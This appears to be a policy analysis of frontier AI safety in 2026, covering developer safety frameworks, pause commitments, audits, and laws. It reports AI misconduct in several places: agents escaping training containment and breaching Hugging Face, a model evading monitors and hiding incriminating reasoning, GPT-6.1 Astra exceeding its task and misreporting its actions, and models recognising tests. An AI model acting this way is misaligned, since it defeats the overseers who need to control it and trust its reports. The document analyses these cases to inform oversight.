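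Detection has improved. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitoring, which alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In a real incident in September, the alert came within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The replay is weaker evidence, because OpenAI built the new monitoring after studying the behaviour it was supposed to catch. Detection was also not the only problem in the summer, since staff received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the test continue.

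Better detection doesn't make a model less likely to try to escape. According to Mediafax, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model from the September incident and planned a new run with extra alignment measures and tests. That run is unlikely to produce a better-behaved model if it still accidentally rewards cheating. The company's September guidelines recommend that agents and people check training tasks for flaws beforehand, and that the scoring penalise models for exploiting flaws. But OpenAI acknowledges that the size of its training runs makes it hard to ensure a model can solve every task in the intended way.

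## Developers' promises to stop

OpenAI's new safety cases cover only one kind of training run. A developer's broader rules on when to hold a model back are in its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities it tracks and how it will respond when a model develops them. Several companies used to promise in these frameworks to stop if their safeguards fell behind. The leading ones, including OpenAI, have since weakened that promise, but OpenAI has stopped work several times in 2026.

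### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability if it could plausibly lead to such harm, tests can measure it, the danger would not exist without frontier AI, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three abilities currently qualify, and each has two capability thresholds.

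| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
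| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

A model that reaches the High capability threshold makes existing dangers worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

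OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, it can add slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to misuse the model. It tests a version that rarely refuses, since an attacker may find a way around refusals. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, because better tools may bring out more later.

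A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs all the evidence, and no score settles the rating automatically. If the model is over a threshold, the group also reviews a report on the safeguards and can recommend release, more tests or stronger protection. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. Only the board can reverse the decision.

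So nobody below the chief executive can veto a release, whereas under the September guidelines any one of several senior leaders can veto a training run. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, want OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

The framework is also vague about how good the safeguards have to be. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI attaches no probability to that phrase. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the 2025 version for clearer thinking than its predecessor, but concluded that without a stated level of assurance it "isn't much of a commitment". The rule on stopping has the same weakness, because OpenAI decides what would meet the Critical standard and therefore when a halt can end.

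### How the promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, by October 2024 Anthropic applied one set of protections to its existing models and had to apply a stricter set once a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or do AI research by itself. Because the commitment covered training as well as release, Anthropic would have had to stop making its models more powerful if it failed to build adequate protections.

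Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each would publish a safety framework and set its own thresholds for intolerable risk. If a company could not keep a model's risk below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments were voluntary, and the frameworks were due by February 2025. In July 2026 the index's reviewers were still urging two of the signatories, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, to publish a full framework.

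In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

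This clause makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unfiltered model, OpenAI's filter protects people less than it did. But the clause doesn't make sense for loss of control, because one company's escaped model does not make another's less harmful, and two badly contained models are roughly twice as dangerous as one. If OpenAI applied the condition about overall risk strictly, it would have to keep its containment in place whatever its rivals did. The promise to stay more protective than the rival adds little, because even weak safeguards are more protective than none. If every company adopted the same clause, the least careful one would lower the standard for all of them.

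Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic retreated from its promise to pause, and the index's reviewers have asked the company to reverse that change. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and puts commitments related to competitors in a separate appendix.

The new version also added ways for outsiders to follow Anthropic's decisions. According to AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy With Risk Reports, External Review*, the company will regularly publish reports on its models' risks and have outside experts review them. It will also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress towards them.

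Anthropic (2026) explained that it had learned about the benefits and shortcomings of its Responsible Scaling Policy over more than two years, and that it wanted to be more transparent and accountable. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports more specifically that earlier versions had tried to set rules for both Anthropic and the industry, and that the capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than the company expected.

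Anthropic's own record supports the point about ambiguity. It gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections without having established that the model needed them, and it was also unsure about Mythos 5. But an ambiguous threshold is a reason to write a clearer one or to stop earlier, not a reason to give up a promise to stop. Separating the two sets of rules explains more, since Anthropic can now recommend a safeguard to everyone without having to adopt it alone. The risk reports may prove more useful than a promise the company could always rewrite, but the company can still publish a worrying report and carry on. It has also kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

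Laws in California and the EU now cover some of these practices. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how it complies, and noted that its framework also includes practices the law doesn't require. The company can still change those extra practices whenever it likes.

### What the AI Safety Index found

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published the summer edition of its index in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies from A to F in each of six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The evidence, gathered up to 3 June, covered 37 indicators across those areas, and five of the companies also answered a survey.

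| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The weakest area across the industry was "existential safety," which includes companies' strategies for preventing extreme outcomes such as a permanent loss of control.

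The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold, and that some made the promise depend on what competitors do. The reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". They also found it unclear who inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

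The institute has a position in this debate, and so do its reviewers. Stuart Russell, one of the seven, was consulted on the text of the pause letter. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several others are also well known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. That is a fair point about business customers, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it won't add those controls.

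The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or split between Bs and Ds. The charge about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new. OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's version 3.0 are both consistent with that charge.

### The August pause

Two months after the index stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI had to decide what to do about Astra, a model then in development. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), about Astra, the next day. OpenAI had rated the hacking ability of earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

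OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, including isolated test environments and limited network access. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

The pause overlapped with the one that followed the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra played no part. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both events as reasons for slowing down. On 18 August "a significant number" of jobs were still waiting to move to safer systems, though the company didn't say how many or what share of its research they made up. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI restarted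 its largest run on 28 August.

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to rate Astra Critical, a rating it had never given a model before. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious browser-component flaws that had become public only between June and August. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also produced an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

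In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, and GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Astra had refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a simulation from the hardest tasks in the test that led to the July breach. In that simulation, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

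These are large improvements, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is less likely to mention incriminating facts in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Monitoring is one of the safeguards OpenAI relies on if alignment fails. Neither September post estimates the remaining risk.

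OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra, and whether that broke its framework depends on how one reads the rule. If the stricter security rules of August count as the safeguards the framework told OpenAI to specify, only work that broke those rules had to stop. That reading is reasonable, but OpenAI wrote the rules while the model was already in use inside the company. In April 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026 it was still planning the update, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company considered the existing framework out of date for models with such hacking skills.

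### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model did not accurately report its actions.

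The faults seem to have come with an improvement in the model's persistence. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the new model was less likely to give up when a task became hard. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Customers value persistence, but it also kept the July agents looking for a way out.

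Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the newspaper did not name the evaluations. Without the names, scores or pass mark, outsiders can't judge how strict the standard was or how far the model fell short of it.

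In the statements reported, Jain never tied the decision to a capability threshold. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in how it tends to behave, which capability thresholds don't measure. OpenAI's framework includes alignment only as one possible safeguard for a model that has already reached a threshold, so a framework of this kind can easily miss a model that is less honest than the last one but no more capable.

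OpenAI had reasons besides safety to be careful that week. It had halted training of its best models days earlier, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day. The decision was probably also a smaller sacrifice than it looked, since GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited at most about two months longer than planned for a newer model.

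### Whether one company can afford to stop

Companies that weaken their promises often argue that stopping alone would only give the market to a less careful competitor. A simple model with two companies can test this argument. Each decides whether to stop for a year or continue. If both continue, each earns 5 units. If both stop, each earns 4, because the income arrives later. If only one stops, it earns 1 and the other earns 8. Each company that continues also adds a 2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each company 100 units, which lowers the expected earnings of both by 2 units.

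| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | Company 4, rival 4 | Company −1, rival 6 |
| Company continues | Company 6, rival −1 | Company 1, rival 1 |

The company is 2 units better off if it continues, whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, the companies are right that stopping alone would leave them worse off.

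The result changes if the danger is greater. Continuing gives a company 4 extra units before it counts the risk, so stopping alone is better once its own work adds more than about a 4% chance of catastrophe. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% is well above that, but it was for AI as a whole, and one company's share in one year could be much smaller. A company may also ignore harm to everyone else and count the catastrophe as a loss of only 25 units, in which case the added risk has to reach at least 16% before stopping is better.

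Shorter pauses lead to smaller losses. If the loss is proportional to time, a month's pause means losing about a third of a unit, and it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than a third of a percentage point. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted between 11 days and a few weeks, and it had a new model on sale soon afterwards. The loss probably stops being proportional when a pause lasts longer than the company's lead, which for the best developers is a few months at most. The original promises had no time limit, since a company would have had to wait until its safeguards were good enough. The competitive argument therefore justifies refusing to stop alone for a year much better than it justifies refusing to stop for a month.

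The table also assumes that the rival's choice is fixed. Suppose instead that the rival will continue if the company does, but might stop if the company stops. Stopping is then the better choice for the company if the chance that the rival also stops is above 40%. There is little sign that rivals are that easy to persuade. PYMNTS headlined its article on the August pause *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic did delay the initial training of new models by six weeks, but it said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident, according to TechCrunch's report on OpenAI's latest proposals.

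OpenAI now makes the competitive argument itself. It wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November) that its September halt had "a real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable standards. It proposed shared capability thresholds, which would put a developer that stops at less of a disadvantage because its rivals would have to stop at the same point. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and developers could pass the first one only if people could still monitor their models.

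Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them. The monitoring requirement could be hard for OpenAI to meet, because it found in its own tests that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model.

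## Independent audits and public testing institutes

Most of the evidence about Astra's safety came from OpenAI, which was selling the model. An independent audit, in which a body outside the company examines its models or safety controls, should give the public better grounds for confidence. But people use "audit" for three different jobs, each of which needs different access.

| Job | Question | Access needed |
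|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What can it do, and how does it behave? | The model, ideally also without its filters, and its written reasoning |
| Checking compliance | Did the company follow its own policy and the law? | Internal records, decision papers, messages and staff |
| Judging residual risk | Is the remaining danger acceptable? | All of the above, and an agreed limit to compare the risk with |

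A company can follow its safety framework fully and still release a dangerous model if the framework is lax. A model can also pass its tests while managers skip reviews that the company's own policy requires.

METR both tests models and reviews companies' arguments about risk. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) could use a version without the usual guardrails and read the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. A month earlier, METR (2026) reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. An auditor can't also judge objectively whether a risk is acceptable until somebody has set a limit.

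### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The heads of Microsoft and several other companies attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

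Infosecurity Magazine describes the Accord's four layers. First, each company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure the models don't break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure the faults get fixed.

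The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. Stan (2026) lists the agreed deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

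The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards for their audit exist. They have no deadline, so a board committee could meet the January target without a completed audit to review.

Each company also writes its own standards. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop shared ones, but the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The agreement carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. None of the four layers gives the auditor power to block a release or requires anyone to publish the findings.

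The board's safety committee could matter more than the auditor, because a board can overrule managers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's corporate structure, reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs that committee at OpenAI, said it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that its questions had delayed others. The campaign found this encouraging but had few details of when or why the committee had acted. An auditor's warning could prompt such a committee to act if its members are willing to delay a profitable product.

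### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires them for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

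| | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Annual audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Main question | Do the company's controls work as intended? | Has the company complied with the Act? |
| Who receives the findings | A committee of the company's board | State officials; the public gets a summary and a redacted report |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |

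The Illinois duty is binding and more open, since the developer must publish the summary and the redacted report within 30 days, according to the software vendor Carahsoft. But the audit mainly checks compliance, so a developer that writes an undemanding safety framework and follows it should pass. The fines are also small for companies of this size. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that a first violation can cost at most 0.2% of the law's revenue threshold, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

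On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors but don't require AI companies to have audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains both laws. Under AB 1405, from 2029 anyone who sells or conducts audits of AI companies' compliance with state law must register with the state. SB 813 creates an optional higher rank, the "independent verification organization", for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, having had such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which gives companies some reason to have one voluntarily.

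Nine days later Newsom ordered the state to begin registering auditors in 2027. He also asked for advice on placing verifiers inside frontier companies and on a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). The objection would be stronger if there were a national audit requirement for California's laws to conflict with. OpenAI supported both bills but said it would prefer Congress to require independent assessments (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026).

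### OpenAI's four outside assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four research groups that will examine its systems from the inside. The company presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms below come mostly from the announcements quoted and summarised in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

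| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases its own monitors may have missed | METR sets its priorities within that run and the agreed access |
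| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs after initial training | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI keeps some control over what Apollo publishes. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers would then know that something was missing but not what it was.

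In September Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but many researchers thought these agreements fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule might well deter employees who have something awkward to report.

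OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, arguing that no independent investigation would let OpenAI decide so much of what outsiders examine. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements describe the same restrictions.

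How much the restrictions matter depends on what is being checked. To find misbehaviour in a training run, METR mainly needs the model and the run's records, which OpenAI has agreed to share. An auditor checking whether managers follow their own policy needs internal messages and staff who will speak candidly. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, staff saw an alert and let the test continue, and no test of the model would have revealed that decision. OpenAI has arranged a good deal of testing but very little auditing of its own conduct. As Zvi points out, none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps to its safety practices and commitments.

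### METR's review of Anthropic

METR had just finished a much deeper review at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up AI development, because such a speedup could produce dangerous abilities before safeguards are ready. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the review, interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use.

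METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the headline figure depends a lot on METR's judgement.

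METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is hard to reconcile with a doubling of progress. Employees may overestimate the help they get, or much of the work may still have to wait for experiments.

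The review was most useful as a check on Anthropic's public statements. In August the company had reported publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version of that report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and the company acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to an Associated Press story published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

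In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By the time METR published the review on 5 November, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

The main gap is in the published evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap"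 for going faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

The second reason is a good one, since publishing methods for faster progress could increase the danger METR was studying. Withholding them also benefits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell which redactions were necessary. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion more valuable. A government body with secure access could provide one without publishing the details.

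### Britain's AI Security Institute

The best-known public body of this kind is Britain's AI Security Institute. The government founded it in November 2023, building on a taskforce that had £100 million in initial funding. Its budget for 2025–26 was about £66 million. It tests frontier models, often before release, and funds outside safety research.

The UK AISI's access to models depends on the companies' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the institute and its American counterpart as voluntary. The institute can't compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a launch. Decisions in another country could also end its access. For example, the American export order on Anthropic's models in June, as written, covered British government testers.

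In December 2025 the institute summarised its tests of more than 30 models. Its staff had found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, but the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The best models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. A private auditor could have produced these results, but the institute can compare rival companies' models without working for any of them.

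Public testers can also have accidents. In August 2026 the institute found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had hacked real people during a cybersecurity test, according to a Guardian story summarised in Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*. Apparently this was the incident OpenAI had described, and the institute was running the test.

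The same story covers the Loss of Control Observatory, which the institute helped to fund. The project collects posts on X in which users report AI systems scheming or evading instructions. It counted more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June. The count leaves out incidents that nobody posted about, and it may have risen partly because people were paying more attention after the summer's breaches. But it covers ordinary use, which laboratory tests don't.

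The institute's largest research fund, the Alignment Project, opened in July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among its first backers, and by early 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million, including $7.5 million from OpenAI. The pause letter's signatories had asked for robust public funding of technical safety research. The fund supports researchers outside the companies, but part of its money comes from developers whose models the institute tests.

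The institute's budget is tiny beside the industry's revenue. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zvi's *AI #190*, so it earns the institute's 2025–26 budget in about half a day. AI companies don't publish comparable figures for safety spending, but their revenue shows how easily they can outbid a public body for staff and computing power. In Jones's estimate for the United States, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk was usually worthwhile. The institute's budget is about 0.002% of Britain's GDP. Jones's figure covers spending by everyone, but companies and other public programmes would have to supply almost all of it for Britain to reach 1%.

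More money would not immediately fix the shortage of people. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite having raised funds, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

### When a model recognises the test

Even with good access and plenty of money, testers can underestimate a model's failure rate if the model detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test and misbehaves in 2% of other cases. If it detects nine tests out of ten, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the rate in ordinary use. Supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 would then take 30,000 trials without a failure instead of 3,000, because only one trial in ten is informative, and no number of trials would be enough if the model detected every test.

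Late in 2026, the British institute found that in nearly every case, one leading model considered whether it might be in an alignment test. This does not prove that the model behaved better as a result, since a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would. Evaluators could check this by comparing cases with and without the suspicion, but there are now few cases without it. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

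One remedy is to study what models do in real work. Apollo plans to check whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert the company during internal use, and METR will examine records from a training run. These records are less artificial than a test, but there are far too many for people to read. In the Hugging Face investigation, the outside researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own.

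### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Accord and the Illinois law, the company hires its own auditor. Financial auditing has long worked this way, and its best-known failure was at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing both fees if it challenged the accounts.

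Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The act barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. Researchers have not consistently found that higher consulting fees make auditors more lenient. A well-known 2002 study by Mark DeFond and colleagues found no link between those fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. But clients paid almost all the auditors in such studies, so the studies provide little evidence about what would happen if somebody else paid.

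Better evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues let some factories choose and pay their auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the change in payment may not explain the whole effect.

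The new state laws copy parts of Sarbanes–Oxley. The Illinois auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. It also bars them from assigning anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. Neither law adopts random assignment or a central fund. Few people are qualified to do these audits, and many of them have worked for the leading developers, so strict rules could leave some audits without anyone competent to do them.

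METR avoids the problem of fees by taking no payment from developers, but it accepts free use of their models, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and it relies on developers to invite it back. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before making it an assessor. A levy on developers could pay for audits without letting them choose the auditor, but an auditor that depends on a company's goodwill for access still has a reason to be lenient. To remove that reason, a government would have to give auditors a legal right of access.

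## Regulators and frontier AI laws

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had a legal right to inspect frontier models, whereas private auditors depend on a developer's goodwill. California and New York instead require developers to publish their safety rules and report certain incidents, but no official there can order them to change a model.

| Law | Demand information | Inspect a model | Largest fine | Order a change | Stop a release |
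|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes | Yes, in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Only the reports listed in the law | No | $1 million per violation | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only the reports listed in the law | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | Yes | Through licensed private assessors | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | In an emergency | In an emergency |
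| China's rules on generative AI | Yes | Yes | Set by other laws | Yes | Yes |

### The EU's rules for the most advanced models

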